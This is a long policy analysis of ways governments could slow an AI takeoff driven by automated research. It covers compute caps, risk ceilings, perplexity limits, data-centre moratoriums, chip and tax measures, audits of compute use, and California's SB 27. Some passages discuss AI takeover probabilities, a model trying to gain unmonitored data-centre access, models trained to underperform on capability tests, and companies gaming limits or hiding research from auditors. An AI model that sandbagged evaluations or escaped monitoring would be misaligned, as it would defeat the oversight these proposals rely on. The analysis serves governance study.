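| IFP's conditional pacing | The US government, using information from companies | An automated research activity crosses a threshold for severe risk | That activity, whose chips and staff move to other work | Research that makes the activity safer |
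| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | Third-party assessors | Forecast risk above the ceiling | Whatever causes the excess risk | A forecast below the ceiling |
| Pachocki's limits | Each company, on its own code | A model predicts text as well as the agreed limit allows | Training beyond that limit | Better monitoring of AI behaviour |

### Tests and the power to block a model

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces the proposed framework, which would also let the government block dangerous deployments. Blocking only public releases would hardly affect the software loop, because a company could still use a blocked model internally for research.

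Amodei's November principles also apply inside the company. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or organisations they license would run their own tests. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check whether the company's safeguards are adequate and work as described. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, internal use or training, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

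Inside access matters most when a company is close to a threshold, because a public summary can obscure how close the company is, as Anthropic's August report did. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Lifland supports the assessments, the tests and the evaluators. He expects disputed judgement calls whenever the government blocks a model, but he would still rather give the government that power than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

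These rules have no built-in delay. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% research compute cap would gain about a year. Rules based on test results, by contrast, may barely delay a model that passes every test. Safety standards don't necessarily slow AI, and a government can slow AI without them. For this reason, Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* against confusing pacing with safety legislation.

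The delay also depends on who has the burden of proof. If officials have to show that a model is too dangerous, the company can continue when evidence is missing. With a safety case, the company has to argue convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, so missing evidence counts against the company. Amodei's proposal would partly shift the burden to companies by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

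### Moving resources once a threshold is crossed

IFP is less sure than Amodei that a slowdown will be necessary. It finds good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how much harm it could do. It therefore wants the government to prepare now and intervene only if severe risks appear.

The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose such risks, and at what level. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work. Some would go to serving customers and developing applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The rest would go to making AI models safer or preparing society for them, for example by strengthening defences against biological attacks.

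The chips would eventually be allocated much as they would under a research compute cap, but companies could keep using them for research until the danger appeared. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will make compromise easier. Someone who expects automated research to change little can accept a strict threshold because they don't expect any company to reach it.

Claude Mythos brought a large jump in hacking ability, and IFP wants to keep such jumps from coming every day. It accepts that AI might still improve much faster than it does today, even if research is paced. One jump of that size every month could still amount to a fast takeoff over a year.

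Choosing the trigger is also difficult. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A threshold for acceleration would therefore have applied to Anthropic only under the company's own tests. The government would have to choose its measure in advance to prevent each side from picking the one that suited it.

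### Perplexity and other measures of capability

Training compute is the easiest trigger to check, but the same amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep becoming 3.5 times more efficient each year, the rate estimated from the Llama and Qwen models, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take less than 10^24 in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it was written to cover.

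In November 2026, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word or word fragment, the model assigns a probability p to the one that actually comes next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always assigned a 50% probability to each of two continuations, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69. Better predictions lower both numbers, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss.

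The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that, since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Loss fell by only 0.23 over that whole advance, so companies would have to measure it very precisely for a limit based on loss to mean much.

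Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not go past a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up. The limits would delay progress only if models reached a step before the safeguards were ready. While a limit held, even millions of automated researchers could not lawfully train a model with a lower loss.

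Companies could still improve models in other ways. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. He thinks this might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If that index has the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year in August, the two models are about a year's progress apart despite having nearly the same perplexity.

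Kaplan also pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so losses may not be comparable across companies. A company could game the limit by choosing code that is harder to predict, to appear further from it. An outside body with a secret test set could make the scores comparable, but they would not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's post supports evaluators inside the companies, while The Rupture Brief finds no outside verifier in OpenAI's proposals.

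A broader index would capture those later gains. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests and perhaps more weight on risky abilities such as AI research. A company might respond by training its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could look for hidden ability by training the model further on AI research tasks, and could use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had done this. annawang would also penalise a developer that wrongly claimed a new model was too weak for the rule to apply.

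### A ceiling on risk

Capability is an imperfect guide to danger, since a strong model under close watch may be safer than a weaker one that nobody monitors. The AI Futures Project considers a direct limit on risk ideal if the government can run it competently. Several independent assessors would get employee-level access to each frontier developer and forecast the existential risk from everything the company planned to do over a set period. The government would then average their forecasts, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies. If the average exceeded the limit, the company would have to change its plans. The assessors have to forecast the risk because an irreversible failure would leave no chance to learn from it.

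The project illustrates the ceiling with a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed, from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. It supposes that the rule could lower the total to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk p, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^54. For a total risk of 40%:

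(1 − p)^54 = 0.60

p = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) = 0.0094

Each company could therefore incur a risk of roughly 1% a month, or about 16% over the whole takeoff. By the same calculation, each company would incur about 2.5% a month at full speed.

Under a monthly ceiling, the total risk still grows with the length of the takeoff. The example keeps the full-speed length of 18 months, but a company that has to reduce its risk will probably take longer. If three companies each stayed at exactly 1% a month, the total would be 42% after 18 months, 60% after 30, and 75% after 46, the same as in the full-speed takeoff. A government that wanted to hold the total at 40% would have to lower the ceiling as the takeoff lengthened. That may be feasible, since slower progress leaves more time for safety research between one capability and the next.

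The risk also doesn't have to be the same every month. The project expects the early months to be safer, so the highest monthly risk it would allow is above the average. For instance, if each company kept its risk to 0.5% a month for the first year, it could run a risk of about 1.8% a month for the last six months without raising the total above 40%.

Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Averaged over the hours in a month, the AI ceiling would be about 14,000 times as high. The project still thinks companies might struggle to meet it during a takeoff. They would need plans for what to do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if a model tried to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. Assessors would also need to be confident that managers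 would follow those plans.

The company could choose how to reduce its risk, for example by withdrawing a misaligned model, paying for closer monitoring or switching to safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. That switch alone would set progress back about ten months if software efficiency doubles every three months, as Forethought assumed. More safety research would help too, but in Gan's model, the extra research that customers could fund at the baseline budget lowers the same 75% only to 51%, so getting to 40% would take more.

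### Whether anyone can judge the risk

A good risk ceiling would gain time when it is most useful. Capping research compute at a constant percentage slows the early part of a takeoff most, whereas under a risk ceiling, assessors could demand more caution as models became more dangerous. If they found little danger, a company could move quickly and use its better models for safety research.

The AI Futures Project called this regime ideal in August but warned that it needed preparation. By November, the project was arguing that it was too early to rely on the regime. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that make a company halt development when auditors reject its safety case for deploying a model. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected,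 even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

In Gan's model, the 18-month takeoff without a cap covers the second half of the capability scale in only 2.9 months. One quarterly assessment could come just before that period and the next just after it, so a limit that depends on those assessments could take effect only after the period had ended.

Westover would object even to a perfect detector of dangerous deployments, because someone could steal a company's algorithms and use them harmfully even if the company had deployed nothing dangerous. The risk ceiling partly meets this objection because it covers all of a company's operations. However, the AI Futures Project admits that assessors would find it hard to account for how one company's progress helps others. Companies might also avoid tests or public releases that could reveal bad behaviour, leaving outsiders with a false sense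 of security.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If assessors were strict, no such model would pass, and the rule would become a pause that could prevent a fast takeoff for as long as governments enforced it. He expects commercial and political pressure to make assessors lenient instead, so that companies carry on as before with official approval.

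A fairly small error in measuring risk could make the risk ceiling ineffective. At full speed, each company incurs about 2.5% risk a month. If assessors underestimated this by a factor of 2.5, they would report 1%, and the ceiling would slow nobody. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's recent acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, a factor of about 2.6, and forecasting the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is much harder than measuring something that has already happened. Errors in the other direction would stop safe work. Westover considers this a lesser problem, but still a problem, because it could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary get ahead.

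The disagreement is partly about how difficult safety is. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Companies could satisfy honest assessors and keep going if Amodei is right, but the assessors would have to stop them, perhaps for many years, if Mowshowitz is.

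A government could also use its discretion to punish a company it disliked, because a biased risk assessment is hard to prove wrong. Favouritism is relatively easy to spot under a compute cap, which applies the same percentage to everyone.

Hubinger would apply risk assessments to a company's internal use of its models. elifland and romeo note that he mostly discusses blocking internal use as part of a risk-based regime. Blocking internal use would act directly on the software loop, because a model that failed its assessment could not help build the next one. The regime would still depend on the assessors noticing the danger.

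Westover would start with limits that don't require judging capability or risk. These could include a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on research compute, set at zero or at 10% of a company's total at the end of 2026. Researchers could develop better methods of risk assessment in the meantime. Leicht also wants to combine resource limits, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence. Amodei's proposed waiting period could fit such a plan. A government agency could lengthen it after a worrying assessment, and it would still last at least 60 to 90 days if an assessment mistakenly found no danger.

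## Slowing investment: data centres, chips, taxes and finance

A government can limit the money available for new AI models through rules on revenue, loans, chips and buildings. Officials don't have to judge how dangerous a model is or tell AI research apart from customer service to apply these rules. But the rules act slowly, because money takes months or years to become computing power, and meanwhile a developer can keep improving its software on the chips it already has.

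### From expected revenue to research compute

The investment loop starts with what companies expect AI to earn. Todd estimates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres for AI developers or for their own models, planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Some of this spending is unrelated to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the 2026 total is about seven times the two developers' revenue, which suggests that much of it is being spent in expectation of future revenue.

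The companies borrow to pay for part of the construction. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. They have also signed long-term contracts. The same four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

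A lot of the money goes to Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, and data centres supplied about 93% of it, according to Xinhua. The chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out. Developers then decide how much of the new computing power to use for research. Better models raise the revenue that investors expect, which leads to more investment.

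Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts this loop and automation into one economic model. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips and data centres, hardware and software research, or ordinary capital. Investment in AI raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. Automation raises output, and the planner reinvests part of the gain in AI. Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand quickly.

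In *GATE*, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, more than thirty times what the four companies planned for 2026. Epoch AI later called that result dubious. The basic version of the model assumes a planner with perfect foresight, while real investors don't know what AI will earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. In an optional part of *GATE*, investors start out uncertain and revise their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to moderate investment.

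The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending suggests that investors' doubt is holding back a lot of investment, though it isn't an exact measure of that doubt, because the model also leaves out market structure, shortages of data and most construction delays. A visible acceleration in AI research could remove some of the doubt, so the investment loop might speed up when governments most wanted to slow it down.

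### Data-centre moratoriums

The broadest proposal in the United States is Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. Without the ban on upgrades, a company could put faster chips into its old buildings. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

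The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Among other things, the laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and let communities veto new data centres. None of the conditions deals with research inside a company. A developer could keep using an unreleased model to improve the next one during the moratorium.

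Siegel and Portuondo found little support in Congress for a data centre moratorium in July 2026 (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, a group of current and incoming House members called on Congress to pass the moratorium bill (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup*, Times Republican, 2026). President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto it.

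States have gone less far. At least 14 had tried to pass moratoriums by mid-June without success, according to ION Analytics (2026). Maine and Vermont came closest, but their governors vetoed the bills. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Data centres had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections in the state by May, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026).

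The New York order spares projects whose state applications were already complete, doesn't affect local permits, and exempts facilities used mainly for research, including university ones, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The state must publish a proposal on connecting large users to the grid by 12 February 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the environmental review has no deadline. A stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, expected a veto.

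Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted data centre approvals on 3 August until the state had audited the projects waiting to join its power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). About 300 large projects faced possible delays, but many others fell outside the order, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026). By then, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

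These measures have barely reduced total investment so far. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that local bans and restrictions have blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. That is about 9% of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026 alone, and a developer that loses one site can often build in another state. Most local opposition is about electricity bills, water and noise, so a data centre without those problems could go ahead however its owner used the chips.

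### Whether installed chips are enough

A software-driven takeoff could run on chips that developers already have, so a moratorium might come too late to matter. One way to test this is with Gan's takeoff model, in which computing power doubles every six months. The table shows how long a takeoff would last if computing power stopped growing at different times and the share of it used for research stayed the same.

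| When computing power stops growing | Takeoff that would have lasted 18 months | Takeoff that would have lasted 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year before the takeoff | 63 months | 14 months |
| At its start | 32 months | 7 months |
| Six months in | 23 months | 6 months |
| One year in | 19 months | 6 months |

Installed chips are enough for a takeoff in every row, but an early freeze makes it much slower. Stopping growth a year before the 18-month takeoff would more than triple its length and probably delay its start. Stopping growth a year into it would add little more than a month. In the six-month takeoff, even a freeze on the first day would add only about five weeks, because few new chips would have arrived in that time anyway.

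The federal bill would act quickly because it would halt construction in progress. A permit pause that began at the start of an 18-month takeoff would do almost nothing to slow it, because a large data centre takes one to three years to build and projects that already have permits would keep adding computing power throughout.

Developers could also offset part of a freeze. If Larsen and Dean's example company stopped serving customers, it would have 30% more chips for research, which would make up for a little over two months of the chip growth lost to the freeze. The company could gain more by outbidding other users for rented chips.

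The case for a moratorium is stronger if software cannot sustain its own acceleration, because progress would then depend on growth in computing power. A moratorium would also weaken the hardware loops, which a research compute cap leaves largely intact. But nobody knows which kind of takeoff is coming, and a moratorium would be costly either way.

Slowing investment in data centres would reduce the economic gains from building them. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this construction has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money pays for imports. The larger loss would be the AI services that people could not use. felipecalerof objects that a moratorium would harm customers as much as research, and would also affect specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which do a lot of good at little risk. A moratorium would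 also give institutions less chance to practise with weaker AI before stronger AI arrived. IFP lists a ban on data centres among the poorly reasoned measures that a public backlash could produce, and wants Congress to ensure that companies can build them in the United States.

### Limiting the supply of chips

A government could interrupt the feedback loop one step earlier by limiting how many AI chips companies may buy. Most of the supply depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so officials would have few companies to watch. The main existing limits are export controls, which the United States uses to hold back rivals while its own companies keep buying.

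A limit on sales slows growth more gently than a construction ban. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, and a government freezes yearly additions at last year's amount. Capacity would still rise by about 60% in the first year and nearly 40% in the second. After two years, it would be 2.2 times today's level, compared with 6.8 times without the freeze. This calculation ignores retired chips. It also assumes that the limit applies to total computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would let capacity grow faster as each chip improved.

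A limit on finished chips would take effect within months, since companies wait about half a year for a large order. A limit on new factories would take several years to have an effect, because a factory started today would not produce chips until around 2030 or later.

felipecalerof rejects restrictions on factories and their equipment, on the grounds that the collateral damage would be overwhelming and that the risk comes from what developers do with the chips. But a long slowdown in chip purchases could have an effect that limits on software lack. Manufacturers learn by producing, and they spread their research costs over a large output. If demand stayed low for years, chips themselves would improve more slowly, which would weaken the chip technology loop. felipecalerof doubts that a slowdown in research would reduce demand by that much, because the industry is already short of computing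 power. A direct limit on sales would reduce output even while customers wanted more.

### The economic case for a tax or a delay

A tax makes AI more expensive but doesn't set how much of it companies may use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a reason to slow the adoption of a technology even when it promises faster growth. In its model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy but may prove disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is greater if the new one is more powerful. The danger seems smaller with each year without a disaster. Society therefore does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

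Surprisingly, in the model it is usually best to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years. Faster growth increases the possible damage, and it also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

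Companies adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use corrects this if it equals the expected damage that a company ignores:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

The technology is disastrous with probability μ. A disaster would strike at the yearly rate λ, and a sector could not switch back with probability η. The damage is δ times the technology's output Q, and the company bears γ times Q. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g adds up the damage over all later years.

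Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses μ = 20%, λ = 5%, η = 50% and ρ = 4%. In a sector where the damage would be four times output and companies would bear half of it, the tax at 2.6% growth is 71% of the technology's output. At 3.8% growth, it is five times output, which amounts to a ban. After 20 years without a disaster, the tax at 2.6% growth would fall to 30% of output.

A fast takeoff could push growth above the discount rate, where the formula no longer works. As growth approaches that rate, the best level of adoption before a disaster falls to zero. This supports delay in general, but policymakers could not use the formula to set a tax rate for 2027.

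The argument also depends on society learning about AI's risks from years without a disaster. If AI became dangerous only above some level of ability, ten safe years with weaker models would be little evidence that the next year would be safe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, but acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the danger. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

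*GATE* can produce the opposite recommendation. It has an option for research spillovers, which assumes that companies invest too little in AI because others share the benefits of their discoveries. Both effects could be real, but a tax makes sense on these grounds only if companies ignore more harm than benefit. For research that could lead to an uncontrolled takeoff, the ignored harm could be enormous.

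### Taxes on AI use and computing power

Acemoglu and Lensman model the use of AI across the economy, without a software loop. Their clearest lesson for a takeoff is that taxing every sector at the same rate usually cannot achieve the best result. If the most dangerous uses are also among the most profitable, companies will adopt them early whatever the rate. They suggest barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. If AI research counts as one of those sectors, this is close to a ban on using new models to build their successors.

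A flat tax on tokens, the pieces of text that models process, would do nearly the reverse. Customers would pay it, while a developer that used its own model for research might pay nothing. Suppose a 20% tax raises prices by 20% and demand has a price elasticity of 1.1. Customers would use about 18% less AI, and the developer's revenue, excluding the tax, would fall by the same proportion. At Larsen and Dean's example company, moving the unused chips to capability research could increase that research by about 5%. The tax would slow the investment loop and slightly speed up the software loop.

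The effect on investment could still be noticeable. If a company's computing power were growing fourfold a year and it paid for all that growth from revenue, losing 18% of the revenue would slow growth to about 3.5-fold. Investors could replace some of the lost money by lending against future profits. A company with customers waiting for capacity might also pass the tax on to them without losing sales.

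Taxing all computing power would avoid the bias towards research. With a fixed budget, a company that paid 20% more for each chip could buy 17% fewer. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the company would be a little over two months behind where it would have been without the tax. A research-compute tax such as felipecalerof's would target the software loop more directly, but officials would have to distinguish research from other uses.

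felipecalerof would use a tax on deployment for a different purpose, to slow job losses. The rate would rise with a model's capability, so that cheap assistants would pay little and systems able to replace workers would pay more. Such a tax would also reduce the reward for building a better model, and so would act on the expected revenue that starts the investment loop. It would require a reliable measure of capability, and it could not rise very high before customers switched to models that they can download and run themselves. The best of these was only about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

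### When one loop slows and the other speeds up

Restrictions on releasing models affect revenue almost immediately. If a developer's revenue is growing tenfold a year because its models keep improving, delaying every new model by three months could leave revenue about 44% lower than it would otherwise have been. The developer would have less computing power only later, after it placed smaller orders. Customers would lose access to better models, and if the rule covered only some developers, they could switch to the others.

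The restriction might speed up AI research inside the company, because chips that would have served the new model to customers could run it for research instead. Anthropic's current pause on the general release of new frontier models, which it adopted to improve its misuse filters, therefore does not by itself slow the software loop. IFP also warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in the leading company. A government that restricted releases for longer would need to restrict internal use too.

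Caps on research compute may instead increase investment, because they leave more chips for customers and so may bring in more revenue. In the extreme case, where prices do not fall, a 20% cap would raise the example company's revenue 2.7-fold, in proportion to its computing power for customers, and the company would eventually own 2.7 times as many chips as it would without the cap. Research would still get only 20% of them, which is 84% of the research compute it would have had without the cap. If falling prices limited the rise in revenue to 9%, research compute would reach 34% of its uncapped level, compared with 31% if revenue did not rise.

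The extra revenue is therefore unlikely to offset the cap in the first round of investment. In the extreme case it comes close, and a second round could more than offset the cap. A limit on the amount of research compute would prevent this, because extra revenue would not let the company exceed it. The company would still accumulate a larger stock of chips, which it could use for research if the law lapsed, and its orders would give chipmakers more money for their own research. A government that also wanted to slow the hardware loops could tax the additional computing power.

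### Financial regulation and falling share prices

Financial regulators could make it harder to borrow for AI. They could require banks to hold more capital against loans for data centres, limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower, or make companies disclose circular deals, such as a chipmaker investing in a customer that spends the money on its chips. If such rules halved the $300 billion of bonds that cloud companies were expected to issue in 2026, and the companies could not replace the money, capital spending by the four largest would fall by about a fifth. At the past year's growth rate, that would set their spending back four to five months.

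The effect would probably be smaller because companies can sell shares, spend their profits or borrow from lenders that bank rules don't cover. Alphabet and Microsoft would cope better than a young developer, so the rules could leave fewer companies developing frontier AI. The rules would also slow both useful and risky construction.

A deeper problem is that financial rules exist to protect lenders and the economy from losses. In its November report, as Reuters described it, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. That warning was about AI earning too little, but if automated research succeeded and revenue soared, loans to developers would look safer, and a regulator concerned only with defaults would have less reason to restrict lending.

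Relying on markets to slow investment has the same weakness. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, and a long slump could slow construction considerably.

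But investment adds to an existing stock of chips. If the four companies cut their planned spending by a quarter, to $555 billion, they would still spend about a third more than in 2025, and their computing power would keep growing. A deeper crash could bankrupt some data centre owners, but others would buy their chips, and a frontier developer with cash left could even end up with more research compute.

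Investment slows when investors doubt that AI will be profitable, which is when a fast takeoff looks least likely. Convincing evidence that AI could automate its own research would probably revive investment. Markets fell in the autumn on bad news about AI, but that doesn't show they would restrain successful AI development that endangered other people.

Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors also worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction, and this worry caused part of the falls. Investors could have this worry even if AI met their expectations. Lenders who expect a ban in 2028 have little reason to finance a data centre that would open that year, so a credible law could slow investment well before it took effect. It could also make developers hurry to finish data centres they had already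 started.

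## Checking compliance and writing the limits into law

Officials can enforce a construction ban by visiting building sites, and a limit on chip sales by checking a few manufacturers' order books. A research compute cap or a waiting period is harder to enforce, because permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips in the same buildings, and an outside observer can't tell whether a chip is answering a customer's question or running an AI that does research. A regulator needs to know how many chips each developer has, what the chips are being used for and which models they run, but at the start only the developer has this information.

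### From company logs to a published figure

Larsen and Dean would get this information through verified compute disclosure, in which a company regularly reports how it uses its computing power and an outside auditor checks the report. The company would log every job on its chips, whether research, customer work, internal use of its models or monitoring. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Research entries would also include the code and datasets. Entries for work by a model would also include the amount of text it processed and, where privacy promises to customers permit, the text itself.

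Links between the entries become more important as AI takes over research. An internal coding agent may look like ordinary office software unless the log links it to the hundred training experiments it launched. Each research entry would therefore link to the agent that started the job and to any further jobs and agents that the job started.

The company would then add up the hours, converting them to one unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip, because an old chip does less computing per hour than a new one. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into those that improve capability and those that don't. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition of capability work, but they think a rough one is good enough if nobody can improve models much with the computing power labelled harmless. The company would also estimate how much of its capacity was idle, including spare machines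 and new racks not yet in use.

About every two weeks, the company would publish the shares with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, since auditors could report confidentially to a regulator instead. But published, audited figures would let each company see whether its competitors had slowed down too.

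### What an error of 6% would allow

Larsen and Dean don't think these steps alone could verify a slowdown. Once a cap costs companies money, they will be under pressure to underreport their research. Larsen and Dean estimate that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure.

According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the jobs they can see match the reported shares and that the company isn't using other computing power that they can't see. The second check requires a complete inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones, and some evidence for it besides the company's own log. Purchase records, rental contracts and electricity use could all help.

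The harm from a 6% error would depend on the limit. The table shows what would happen if a company did undetected research on 6% of its total computing power. The last row applies the 15% cap that freezes the amount of research compute, after two years in which the company's total compute doubled every six months.

| Permitted research share | Actual research share | Actual research compared with the limit |
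|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 21% | 1.4 times |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 times |
| 0.9% (15% cap, frozen for two years) | 6.9% | 7.4 times |

A 6% error weakens a moderate cap but makes a freeze almost meaningless. A freeze would gain far more time, but auditors would have to get the error well below 1% to enforce it for long.

The 6% is a forecast about audits that Larsen and Dean propose, and they say they are not very confident in any of the proposal's details. Some independent work suggests that part of the auditing is feasible. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied developers who split or modify their jobs to avoid regulation, and concluded that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could probably detect this. Their method relies on a provider separate from the developer. Google trains its models in its own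 data centres, so an auditor would have to do the provider's part there.

A company's report can be false even if nobody decides to deceive the auditor. If managers want a low research figure, staff may classify one doubtful project after another as harmless. A few employees could also hide research from their own managers. Larsen and Dean want companies to report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, such as their financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for the figure would have good reason to check it before the auditor did.

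### Why other limits need the same check

Lifland argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips depends on verified disclosure, because any rule fails if a company can ignore it on chips that nobody monitors. To enforce a waiting period, auditors have to know that none of the company's internal jobs run the new model and that outside research done with the model does not get back to the company. If a company needs approval for large training runs, auditors have to know that no unapproved run is under way in another data centre. They also have to verify compliance with a rule that only requires safeguards, such as constant monitoring of AI agents.

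Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments. They are strongest for the chip inventory, which all of these rules require. A limit on the size of training runs might require less detail about how a company uses its chips, because auditors would only have to recognise very large jobs. But companies could still improve their software under such a limit. Slowing that too requires a record of their smaller experiments, and therefore full disclosure.

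### What SB 27 would require

California's SB 27, the *Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, would turn much of this into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

The bill's limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, this is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research, including staff pay, over the past 12 months. The 10^25 threshold matches the one in EU law. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the current threshold in California and New York ten times higher, at 10^26.

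| Part of the bill | Start | What the bill leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of computing power for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
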